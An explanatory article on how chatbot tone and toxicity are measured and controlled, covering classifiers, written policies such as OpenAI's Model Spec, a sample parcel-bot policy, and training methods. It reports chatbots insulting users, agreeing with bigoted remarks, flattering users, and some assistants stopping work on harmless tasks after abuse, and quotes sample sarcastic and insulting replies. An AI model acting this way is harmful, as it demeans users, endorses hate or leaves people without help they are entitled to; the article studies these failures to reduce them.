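# Tone and non-toxicity in deployed language models: how conversational style is controlled and measured

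## What a toxic reply is and which parts of a chatbot set its tone

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text that people wrote. Some of that text contains insults, so a model can produce them too. Companies that offer chatbots to the public want replies to stay civil, even when the user is rude, abusive or threatening. They work towards this at several points, from training the model to designing the app around it.

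Suppose a user asks a coding assistant why a script that should add up a column of sales figures prints zero. The assistant suggests a change, but the script still prints zero. The user says so, then calls the assistant useless, then writes, "You're a worthless pile of junk. Fix it." A civil reply would be, "That fix missed the cause. The column holds text, so convert each entry to a number before adding." A sarcastic reply would be, "What a thorough bug report. The column holds text, so perhaps a mind like yours can work out the conversion to numbers." An insulting reply would be, "You're too stupid to read your own file. The column holds text. Convert it to numbers."

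The replies all give the same diagnosis and remedy but differ in *tone*, the manner of a reply (its warmth, formality, bluntness or swearing) as distinct from its content. *Politeness* is the part of tone that shows regard for the other person. A polite reply doesn't have to be soft, and the civil one here is fairly blunt. The sarcastic reply is impolite even though it contains no rude words. Researchers call an insult carried by sarcasm or insinuation implied impoliteness.

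*Toxicity* means rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language. In practice it is nearly always measured with a toxicity classifier, a separate model that reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Perspective, a widely used classifier, defines a toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion". Whoever uses a classifier must choose the score above which a text counts as toxic. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.6, and *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a set of safety tests for chatbots, uses 0.5, so a reply that scores 0.55 would count as toxic only in the second. The choice of tool matters even more. When Dinan and colleagues sent offensive messages to a chatbot called DialoGPT, at least one of three detectors flagged 44% of its replies, but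 all three never flagged the same reply. They also note that offensiveness is subjective and depends on a community's norms, so no detector can settle whether a reply is offensive.

*Escalation* is a rise in hostility from one turn of a conversation to the next, by either party. If a classifier scored the four user messages in the coding example at 0.02, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95, the increases would be 0.13, 0.45 and 0.35. The last message is clearly a hostile turn, meaning it insults, threatens or abuses the assistant. The assistant's insulting reply is also an escalation, which a monitor that scored only the user's messages would miss.

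### Rude models, abused models and requested insults

A chatbot can be rude to a user who has not been abusive. In January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, to debug and change some code. It replied "Get lost" and called one request "dumb". The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that this happened twice in two hours and that, by the user's account, the requests contained no prohibited or sensitive language. Tencent apologised, called the incident a rare anomaly in the model's output, and said it had found no sign in its logs that a human had typed the replies.

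A toxic reply is different from abuse aimed at the model and from toxic text that a user asks for. A novelist may want threats for a villain, and a court translator needs insults translated faithfully. An accurate translation of a threat scores high on toxicity classifiers even though the assistant's tone towards its user is fine.

Abuse of a chatbot is easily confused with requests for toxic content because the same tools are used to detect both. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) audited 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them with people trying out and comparing models. It compared a list of word patterns, designed to catch hostility towards the assistant, with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which looks for toxic content of any kind. The classifier flagged 16,484 user messages for harassment or hate, and the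 pattern list caught only about a fifth of those. A language model then graded 223 of the flagged messages that the list had missed. Only 18 of them (8.1%) targeted the assistant, while most of the others asked it to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. Treating the classifier's count as a count of abuse would therefore be badly wrong. The paper's corrected estimate is that about 0.9% of user messages in this traffic mistreat the assistant.

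*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users were the main source of toxicity in real chats, because they wrote toxic messages themselves and encouraged the assistant to write them. Spontaneous toxicity from the assistant was very rare. The high toxicity scores reported in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) came from requests of the form "Say something toxic about" some person or group. Those scores measure whether ChatGPT complied, and are weak evidence of how it would treat someone asking for help with a broken script.

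### How a reply comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The operator's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's own earlier replies form one long sequence. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next token; software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If c stands for the conversation so far and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of a reply, the probability of that reply is

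P(y₁ … yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

This procedure can still produce an insult, though with low probability, and a large service generates a great many replies. If one reply in a million were insulting, a chatbot that wrote fifty million replies a day would send about fifty insults daily. Tencent's explanation of a low-probability anomaly is therefore at least arithmetically plausible.

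Pre-training, the first phase of training, sets these probabilities from an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the resulting model to a very sophisticated autocomplete. The fuller account, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), explains that this base model can already serve as a crude assistant when the developer lays out the input as a dialogue and has the model fill in the assistant's part, but its tone isn't fixed. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) tested base versions of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found that offensive prompts tended to draw offensive replies, with toxicity probabilities that sometimes exceeded 98%. Choosing cleaner text for pre-training has limited benefit. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) included a model trained only on Wikipedia, which produced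 toxic text at rates similar to the other models when given a prompt to continue.

*Post-training* comes after the model has learned from raw text, and it gives the model the conversational style and habits of an assistant. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make replies they prefer more probable and replies they dislike less so. Of the layers that set a chatbot's tone, post-training has the widest reach, because it changes the model's behaviour even in conversations that nobody foresaw. In the comparison of Llama and Mistral, the post-trained versions cut toxicity probabilities by more than 30% in some cases, but not to zero. Post-training is also an imprecise way to serve different customers, since a bank and a games company may rent the same model and want it to behave quite differently.

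An operator can set a chatbot's tone with the *system prompt*, the instructions it places before the user's first message. A bank can ask for formality and a games company for banter, and either can rewrite its instructions in a few minutes. The operator's control is limited because the system prompt and the user's messages form one sequence of tokens, so the user's messages also affect the reply. Giving the model a virtuous persona doesn't guarantee non-toxic replies either. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* reports that when ChatGPT was assigned the persona of "a good person" and then asked for toxic remarks, the worst of its repeated answers still had an average toxicity score above 0.5.

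A classifier may then check the user's message, the drafted reply, or both. It can catch a toxic draft that post-training and the system prompt failed to prevent, but it cannot improve the draft, so the product must show something else, often a fixed sentence. Dinan and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison of several methods, giving a fixed reply whenever the classifier flagged either the message or the draft was the most successful overall. The classifier tends to miss toxic language that contains no offensive words, so the sarcastic answer about the sales column might well get through.

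The product, meaning the app or website in which the model runs, controls whether a reply is withheld or a chat is closed. A model can write that it is leaving, but this does not itself close the chat. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used scripted five-message conversations in which a user with a harmless task, such as coding, became increasingly abusive. In four of the conversations, the assistant's fourth reply said, without conditions, that it would not continue. The script sent the fifth message anyway, and only one of the four assistants repeated the announcement.

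### Why the conversation so far matters

Each token depends on all the text before it, so hostile text makes a hostile continuation more probable. This pattern appeared in models without assistant training. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, reported that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reviewed the first week of a limited public preview, in February 2023, of a chat version of its search engine. GeekWire reported at the time that Microsoft had found that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies that didn't match the tone it had designed. One cause Microsoft gave was that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. The company was considering a tool that would let users clear the context and start again.

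Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, isolated the effect with a paired experiment. They simulated online discussion threads in which several AI participants replied to an opening post, and ran each thread twice. They instructed the first participant to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other, and gave all the others identical neutral instructions. When the participants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and could see the whole thread, the neutral participants' average toxicity was 0.27 higher in the hostile run, on the 0-to-1 scale of the Detoxify classifier. Some replies were much worse than the average suggests, with one in twenty scoring 0.93 or more.

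They also tried to stop the spread, this time using Llama 3.1 8B. The most informative measure is the score that only the worst 5% of later replies exceeded.

| What Wang and colleagues applied | Average toxicity of the final reply | Score exceeded by the worst 5% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.905 |
| Classifier on the output | 0.020 | 0.651 |
| Extra post-training against toxic replies | 0.060 | 0.780 |
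| Rewriting toxic passages in the history | 0.031 | 0.175 |
| History, memory and training measures together | 0.011 | 0.103 |

An output filter makes the last message look fine but leaves much of the problem in place. Cleaning the conversation history does much more to reduce severe cases. Even a summary can carry some hostility forward. Many systems compress a long conversation into a short memory, and in the GPT-4o mini runs every such summary scored below the 0.5 toxicity threshold. Yet when participants saw only the summary, the message that followed it scored about 0.10 higher on average if the conversation had a hostile start. Averaged over whole threads, the difference was only about 0.01, so summaries seem to carry less hostility forward than raw transcripts do, and the size of their effect is less certain.

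The experiment used small models playing "engaged users" in imitation Reddit threads. It is good evidence for the mechanism but poor evidence for how often a customer-service assistant would snap at someone. It would take different tests to show whether current assistants match a user's rudeness, a habit called impoliteness reciprocity in people.

The history can affect tone even if it contains no quarrel with the assistant. Nudo and colleagues asked models to write replies as particular users of the social network X. The models rarely wrote anything toxic when told only the user's political leaning, but did so more often when given 30 of the user's past tweets, and Google's models then exceeded the human rate of about 5%. Marks and colleagues cite work in which emotional conversations moved a model's internal state away from the region associated with its usual assistant character, which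 made the model behave less like an assistant.

Yuanbao's second lapse may have a similar cause. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) describes a man in Xi'an who wanted a festive image for Chinese New Year's Eve. After he tried several times to correct the result, Yuanbao produced an image with an obscenity about his mother instead of a greeting. Tencent blamed abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions. In human writing, people often lose patience after repeated corrections, and a model trained on such writing could reproduce the pattern. Tencent's explanation is too general to confirm this guess.

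### From starting trouble to going along with it

Early worries about chatbots centred on systems that offended people more or less on their own. Microsoft, for example, had to shut down its bot Tay for offensive language. Dinan and colleagues called this the instigator effect, in which the system generates harmful content. They distinguished it from the yea-sayer effect, in which the system agrees with a user's harmful content or responds to it badly. (They also named an impostor effect, which covers false impressions of what the system is or can do and has little to do with tone.) Their example of a yea-sayer is another Microsoft bot, Zo, which answered "Heck women" when told that women exaggerate their problems at work. The distinction matters for measurement because a reply such as "I know, right?" looks harmless unless one also reads the message before it.

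Systems of that period both gave offensive replies and agreed with offensive statements. In tests with 180 inputs per setting, at least one detector flagged 2.8% of replies from the larger version of Facebook's BlenderBot after innocuous messages and 28.3% after offensive ones. For DialoGPT, the figures were 8.9% and 44.4%. A classifier judged that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreed with 40% of 510 derogatory statements about social groups. *Just Say No* (2021) suggests that dialogue models learn to agree with offensive remarks from Reddit, where users agree with such remarks much more than with others. Further training on cleaner conversations only partly reduced this tendency.

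Post-training has since made unprovoked insults rare enough to be newsworthy. The toxic replies that remain tend to depend on context, such as an assigned persona, a long session or a large amount of hostile text, so a test that sends one message and scores one reply will miss most of them. The old categories also fit poorly when a user abuses a coding assistant. If the assistant insults the user back, it is an instigator because it produced harmful content itself, but it was also responding to abuse, which Dinan and colleagues discuss under yea-sayers. An assistant can now also fail the user without using toxic words. Some of the models that Guey and colleagues tested in July 2026 responded to sustained abuse by stopping work on a harmless task.

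## Writing down the tone the model should have

Whether those assistants were wrong to stop work depends on what their makers wanted. If a company hasn't written down the tone it wants, the people who rate replies and write tests have to decide for themselves. For example, the civil reply about the sales column began "That fix missed the cause." One rater may score it low as cold because it offers an upset user no sympathy, while another may score it high for getting to the point. Neither rater is mistaken, because nobody has told them which quality the company prefers.

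The same problem affects test results. Suppose two testers read the same 100 replies, nine of which swear about a software bug and three of which swear at the user. A tester who counts all swearing as a fault reports a 12% failure rate, while one who counts only swearing at people reports 3%. A toxicity classifier's score can't show which tester is right, because it doesn't depend on what the operator wanted. Writing down the target before testing also matters, because a company that decides what counts as a fault after seeing the results will be tempted to choose a standard its model already meets.

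The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, similarly argues that written specifications in general let outsiders tell whether a company intended an odd response and whether it met its own target. Developers in several countries now publish such documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one.

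### How OpenAI's rules on style changed

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The first version appeared in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists respect for social norms among that version's objectives, under the heading "Reflect well on OpenAI".

The version of 12 February 2025 gave every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Platform rules were at the top, and nobody outside OpenAI could override them. Next came instructions from developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models), and then those from users. At the bottom were guidelines, which were defaults that the model could drop when the context showed that they didn't fit. Avoiding swearing was a guideline. In OpenAI's example of an exception, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate needn't mention swearing,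 because the request implies it. If the rule had been a user-level default, one step higher, the user would have had to ask for swearing explicitly.

When instructions conflict, the model should ignore any that contradict a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced. For example, if a games company tells its pirate chatbot to keep its language fit for children and a player asks it to swear like a sailor, the chatbot should follow the company's instruction, which ranks above the player's. If the company had given no such instruction, the chatbot would swear as asked.

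It is less clear how these rules apply to an abusive user. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority, so one sarcastic reply doesn't justify another. But context can override a guideline, and a user who insults the assistant has changed the context. The pirate example suggests that this still doesn't permit the assistant to swear back. Context matters in that example because it shows what the user wants, and few people who insult a coding assistant want to be insulted in return.

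In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) kept the pirate example and added a level of authority that lets the company vary its rules by product or by the user's age. The revision of 29 October 2026 organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compared it with the version of 18 August, which had a chapter on appropriate style, with entries on being warm, loving humanity, using a particular text format and keeping spoken replies short. OpenAI removed that chapter and most of the detailed guidance in it. At the start of the new text, OpenAI explains that it deliberately left many details of style and personality to users' preferences.

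OpenAI also added a default on following social norms. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following the relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI now places respect for norms under concern for other people, whereas in 2024 it placed it under the company's image. Under such a default, whether profanity is acceptable depends on the setting. A mild swear word may suit a chat about a lost football match but be out of place in a letter from a bank. The default is less helpful with rude users, because norms differ on how someone should answer an insult. For example, a shop assistant has to put up with more than a friend would.

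The new section on context and memory also matters for tone. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and that an inferred preference must never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If a user once asked the model to talk like a foul-mouthed pirate, it should therefore not use that vocabulary when the user asks about taxes a week later. Similarly, if a bank has asked for formality, the model should stay formal however much a customer seems to enjoy banter.

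Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, disputes that OpenAI removed only matters of style. He objects to the loss or downgrading of kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he wanted moved up the hierarchy. His objection is fair, particularly for rude users, because kindness, unlike a format preference, affects whether an assistant answers abuse with contempt. The value of care may include kindness, but a rater would have to infer from it what the older text stated.

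### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's focus on character with OpenAI's focus on rules of action, and thinks the 2026 Model Spec may have widened the difference.

The two companies have similar policies on swearing, however. Anthropic lets users ask Claude for crude language and, separately, for blunt or harsh feedback. Operators can restrict what users may change, but they can't direct Claude to demean users in ways the users wouldn't want. A shop could give its bot a gruff manner, for example, but couldn't have it mock customers who ask for refunds. Anthropic also wants Claude to adapt its voice to the setting, as an actor would, while keeping the same underlying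 values and personality.

The constitution is more explicit about rude users. Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to set boundaries openly in cases of insult, malice or sustained abuse, and it has given some Claude models a way to end abusive chats. *Boundary setting* means that the assistant explicitly responds to the user's tone or treatment of it, for example by saying "I'll keep working on this, but please stop insulting me." A tester at a company that wants its bot to ignore insults would mark that sentence as a failure, but it would be acceptable under Anthropic's constitution.

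### Choices in writing a tone policy

A company has to decide how far its assistant should match the user's *register*, the level of formality in their language. A stiff reply to a relaxed message can seem cold, and users differ in what they like. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a January 2026 change that made one model's default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. Users could still choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. The case for a steady register is that hostile messages already make a model more likely to give hostile replies, and an instruction to match the user would increase that tendency. The model can also misread the user, since "you absolute idiot" may be a joke or an attack. A workable compromise is to match formality and length but never hostility, so that an angry customer who writes in short sentences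 gets a calm reply in short sentences.

The choice between detailed rules and general values is harder, and OpenAI has argued for both. In its 2025 texts, it conceded that a model could in theory derive the right default from general principles, but held that doing so on the fly was impractical and made behaviour less predictable. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the 2026 revision, instead stresses that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The two positions are compatible because models have become better at applying principles.

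Anthropic also warns that a model that learns to follow a rule even where it helps nobody may draw the wrong lesson about what kind of assistant it is. For example, a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to answer every swear word with the same warning could conceivably teach it to treat upset people as offenders. Anthropic grants that detailed rules make violations easier to spot. Two raters will nearly always agree on whether a reply contains a swear word, but much less often on whether it shows care.

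How detailed written guidance on tone should be probably depends on who is writing it. Many businesses build on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and any detailed style rule would be wrong for some of them. A company that runs a single bot knows its customers and setting, so it can be specific.

That division of labour depends on what developers and users may change. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose users to competitors. The argument is reasonable for games and shopping, but weaker for a benefits office or a landlord's repair line, whose users can't go elsewhere. Letting users change the tone accommodates those who like swearing or harsh criticism. The risk is that a user asks for cruelty in a bad moment, or that someone else reads the result. It therefore makes sense to let users loosen formality more easily than they can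 switch off basic respect.

Swearing at a situation also differs from swearing at a person. A model that says "That damn export has failed again" is taking the user's side against the software, whereas one that says "You've broken the damn export again" is blaming the user. A policy that bans both is easy to enforce and safe in front of children, but it makes some casual conversations stilted. A policy that bans only swearing at the user fits better with what people find hurtful, but the target isn't always obvious. The model might say "Whoever wrote this formula was a bloody fool" without knowing that the user wrote it. Anthropic treats crude language and harsh feedback separately, which is useful here because a user who has agreed to swearing hasn't necessarily agreed to be sworn at.

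### A tone policy for a parcel company

Suppose a firm called Tern Parcels runs a bot that answers questions about late and missing deliveries. Its one-page policy starts with a few standing rules. The bot writes short, plain sentences. It never swears, even on request, because customers of all ages use it. It apologises once when the company is at fault. Customers may ask for shorter or more formal replies, but only the company can change anything else. Rude customers get as much help with a delivery as polite ones. If a message fits several rows of the table below, the bot follows the lowest one.

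| What the customer writes | Wanted reply | Fault to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral complaint: "My parcel was due on Monday and it isn't here." | "I'm sorry it's late. It reached the local depot this morning and should arrive tomorrow before noon." | Blaming the customer, or burying the delivery time under sympathy |
| Swearing at the situation: "Where the hell is my damn parcel?" | The same reply as above | Swearing back, or telling the customer to mind their language |
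| Insult to the bot: "You're useless. A brick could do your job." | "The date I gave you earlier was wrong, and I'm sorry. Your parcel should arrive tomorrow before noon." | Sarcasm, a returned insult, grovelling, or an icy reply that leaves out the delivery time |
| Threat to a person: "If that driver is late again, I'll break his legs." | "Your message threatens our driver, so I've passed it to our safety staff. I can still refund your delivery charge." | A counter-threat, a joke, or any detail of the driver's name or route |
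| Hatred of a third party: "Your driver was foreign. They're all thieves." | "I don't accept that about any group of people. We have no record of a delivery, so I've opened a claim for your parcel." | Agreeing, giving a long lecture, or refusing to open the claim |

The swearing row deliberately repeats the neutral reply because the customer wants the same information in both cases. A tester can check the policy by comparing the bot's answers to the two messages. If the answer to the customer who swore is shorter or colder, the bot has failed, even if a classifier gives that answer a toxicity score near zero. It would also fail, even with a similar score, if it answered the insult with "What a charming comparison" and then gave the correct delivery time.

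Tern chose not to have its bot set a boundary after a single insult, because a remark about manners does little to help a customer with a missing parcel. A firm whose human staff take over difficult chats might choose differently, because a customer who gets used to abusing the bot may also abuse the person who takes over. The threat row depends on the product as well as the model, because the bot may say it has alerted the safety staff only if the app actually sends the alert. A threat that nobody could take seriously, such as one to smash the bot's servers, should be treated as an insult.

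Testers should report results for each row separately so the company can see what to fix. If Tern runs 40 tests on each of the five rows and the bot fails six of the insult tests and no others, its overall failure rate is 3% (6 of 200), but its failure rate in the insult row is 15% (6 of 40).

### The gap between the document and the model

Models don't always follow the written policies they are trained on. OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, but both 2025 versions said that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the same about the 2026 revision, and describes tests of new training methods to teach the values. So when TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described unexpected swearing in August 2026, the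 existence of a written standard alone didn't show whether OpenAI had intended it.

Outsiders can measure how far models depart from their written specifications. OpenAI made this easier in February 2025 by releasing a set of its test prompts and putting its Model Spec in the public domain, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published specifications and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. That figure covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often models break rules on tone.

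In its main analysis, *SpecEval* used each developer's own models to judge replies from that developer's models. When a judge marks a reply as a violation, the model may have broken the rule, the judge may have misinterpreted it, or the rule may be ambiguous. A rule such as "follow the relevant social norms" is especially prone to ambiguity, and further training won't fix that until someone writes down which norms apply.

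## Training the model to stay polite

Once a company has written down the tone it wants, it can train the model towards it. Developers do some of this work before post-training, when they choose the text that the model will learn from. They do most of it during post-training, when they show the model good replies and then raise the probability of the replies that people prefer.

### Filtering toxic text, and what that loses

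*IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making models less toxic, describes two filters that replace training examples with clean text. The simpler one replaces every example that contains a word from a list of bad words. The other replaces any example that the Detoxify classifier scores above 0.25. A word list would drop a harmless forum post saying "this damn printer has jammed again" but keep an impolite one saying "perhaps a mind like yours can work it out". A classifier judges the whole text, which helps, though it may also miss the sarcasm.

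Both filters throw away a whole example because of one bad part. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. They were trying to remove medical knowledge rather than rudeness, and found that filtering tokens weakened the unwanted ability as much as dropping whole documents did, but did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. Insults may be harder to remove this way, since many consist of ordinary words.

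A model trained on few insults may also be bad at recognising them, and a bot like Tern's has to tell a threat against a driver from swearing about a parcel. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. The paper's own experiment suggests that filtering can also make toxic replies harder to train away later. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then applied different kinds of post-training and had each model continue prompts that tend to draw toxic text. The scores below are Perspective scores from 0 to 100.

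| Share of 4chan text | Before post-training | After fine-tuning on example replies | After direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.15 | 28.00 | 29.67 |
| 10% | 46.08 | 25.78 | 13.02 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out much more toxic but ended up much less toxic, at least after direct preference optimisation, a method explained below. With 20% 4chan data, the final toxicity score rose again, to 15.97. Li and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that more examples of toxicity make the concept easier to separate from unrelated ones. When a model has few examples, they argue, these concepts overlap, so training can't suppress toxicity cleanly.

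This is a surprising result from a very small model, and the 10% version was also trained on more text in total. It does mean that a company shouldn't judge a filter by how polite the model is straight after pre-training. It doesn't mean that a company should collect abuse from 4chan, and Li and colleagues say the right amount of toxic data has to be found by experiment. The result also depends on the post-training staying in place, so a customer who later undoes it could be left with the more toxic model.

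Another option is to keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues added a sentence before each training text to indicate whether it was toxic, then at test time included a statement in the prompt that the post was non-toxic. This cut the score from 41.40 to 18.99 on prompts about minority groups, but only from 31.15 to 30.09 on the prompts used in the table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among the model's safeguards without defining it, but the term may refer to a similar method.

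### Showing the model good replies to rude users

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The developer takes a conversation c, supplies the reply that the assistant should have given, and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log P(y₁ … yₙ | c),

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example reply. The loss falls as the reply becomes more probable. For Tern's insult row, c would end with "You're useless. A brick could do your job" and the example reply would apologise for the wrong date and give the right one.

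The model learns directly only from the conversations in its training data, so if every example starts with a calm request, it has no example of how to reply after three insults. Ordinary chat logs contain few hostile messages. At the rate Zeng and colleagues estimated, only about 900 of every 100,000 user messages would mistreat the assistant, so a developer who wants many hostile conversations has to look for them or write them.

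Training also requires examples of good replies, and one way to get them is to instruct a model to write them. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta did this when it trained LLaMA-2-Chat for safety. Meta put a safety instruction before each prompt, collected the replies, and then fine-tuned the model on the prompts and replies without the instruction. The model learned to reply as if the instruction were still there. A company could do the same for tone with an instruction such as "Stay courteous and keep helping, however the user behaves."

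Imitation is limited because each example shows the model a good reply but not the similar replies it should avoid. The civil and sarcastic answers about the sales column share most of their content, so a model trained only on the civil one may still give the sarcastic one a fair probability.

### Collecting preferences and training a reward model

Developers also collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to the same conversation, and a person marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare replies than to write exemplary ones.

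For tone, the most useful pairs have the same content but differ in manner. If the rude reply in a pair also contains the wrong delivery date, the person will reject it, but we can't tell from the choice whether the date or the rudeness was to blame. *TurnWise* (2026), a paper on training models for longer conversations, uses a cheap way to make pairs that has this weakness. It takes the preferred reply from a strong model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) and the rejected one from a weaker model (GPT-3.5 Turbo), so nobody has to label anything. But if both replies are polite, as they usually will be, the model learns little about politeness from the pair.

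The pairs should also come from every stage of a conversation. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training an open language model on n samples from each conversation with n assistant messages, where each sample contains the full history up to one of those messages. For the coding user who went from "it still prints zero" to "worthless pile of junk", this method would produce pairs at each level of hostility.

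The next step is a *reward model*, which learns from the comparisons to give any reply y a score r(y). (The score also depends on the conversation, which the formulas here leave out for brevity.) The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b), often written σ(r(a) − r(b)). If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

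To train the reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the reward model scores the polite reply 2 points higher and the rater chose that reply, the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose the rude one, the loss is 2.13, and training pulls the scores closer together. A gap of 2 corresponds to raters preferring the polite reply about seven times in eight. Some of the disagreement would come from raters who think an abusive user deserves a sharp answer, which is one more reason to give raters a written policy.

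Meta trained a separate reward model for safety. A separate model could also make sense for tone, because when a single score covers everything, a correct but sneering answer can score higher than a polite one that is slightly less complete.

### Optimising against the reward

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. Let p₀ be the starting model, usually the one that came out of fine-tuning, and p the model in training. The aim is to maximise

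average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

with both averages taken over replies that p writes. The second average, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it drifts from its starting point. The number β sets the price of drifting.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from. If raters liked apologies, for example, the highest-scoring reply might be one that apologises excessively. Similar problems have occurred in practice. In 2025 OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and experiments have linked training for warmth to lower accuracy.

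The best possible p has a simple form. At the optimum, the developer can't gain by moving a little probability from one reply to another, so r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) must be the same for every reply. Solving for p gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reward training therefore multiplies the starting probabilities. It can make a rude reply much rarer, but if the starting model could produce that reply at all, the optimum still gives it some probability.

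An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for hostile users. Suppose every reply is either polite or rude, polite replies score 2 points more, and β = 1. Training then divides the odds of a rude reply (its probability divided by that of a polite one) by e² ≈ 7.4. The starting model is rude 2% of the time in calm conversations and 40% after a long run of abuse.

| Illustrative example | Calm conversation | Hostile conversation |
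|---|---|---|
| Rude replies before reward training | 2% | 40% |
| Odds of rude to polite before | 0.0204 | 0.667 |
| Odds after dividing by 7.4 | 0.00276 | 0.0902 |
| Rude replies after reward training | about 0.3% | about 8% |

The reward and the improvement in the odds are the same in both columns, but a user who has been abusive still gets a rude reply about one time in twelve. This barely shows in the overall average. If 1% of conversations were hostile, about 0.36% of all replies would be rude, and nearly a quarter of the rude replies would come from those hostile conversations.

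The developer could try to fix this by strengthening the reward. To get the hostile figure down to 0.3%, the gap would have to be about 5.5 points, which corresponds to raters preferring the polite reply 99.6% of the time. Halving β to 0.5 would cut the figure to about 1.2%, but it would also weaken the penalty on every other kind of drift, including grovelling. Lowering the starting rate is probably better. If fine-tuning on good replies to hostile users first brought the 40% down to 10%, the original reward would then reduce it to 1.5%.

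The training data should include long hostile conversations, both in the example replies and in the comparisons. The arithmetic assumes that the reward gap is the same in calm and hostile conversations, which is probably optimistic. A reward model trained only on calm conversations may score replies to abuse incorrectly, and raters may be more forgiving of a sharp reply to an abusive user. If the gap fell to 1 in hostile conversations, about 20% of replies there would still be rude. The formula also describes a perfect optimum, which real training only approaches, and mostly in the kinds of conversation included in the training data.

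In Wang and colleagues' experiment with hostile discussion threads, extra post-training lowered the average toxicity much more than it lowered the worst scores.

### Training from written principles

Collecting comparisons of replies to abuse is slow and unpleasant because people have to read a great deal of abuse, but a model can do much of the work. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI and has used forms of it since 2023. The model criticises and revises its own drafts. Suppose it answers Tern's customer with "What a charming comparison. Your parcel should arrive tomorrow before noon." The developer asks the model to criticise the draft against a written principle, such as "Never mock the customer, even when the customer is rude." The model points out the sarcasm and writes a new version without it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the new versions, leaving out the criticism,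 so that it learns to write such replies straight away.

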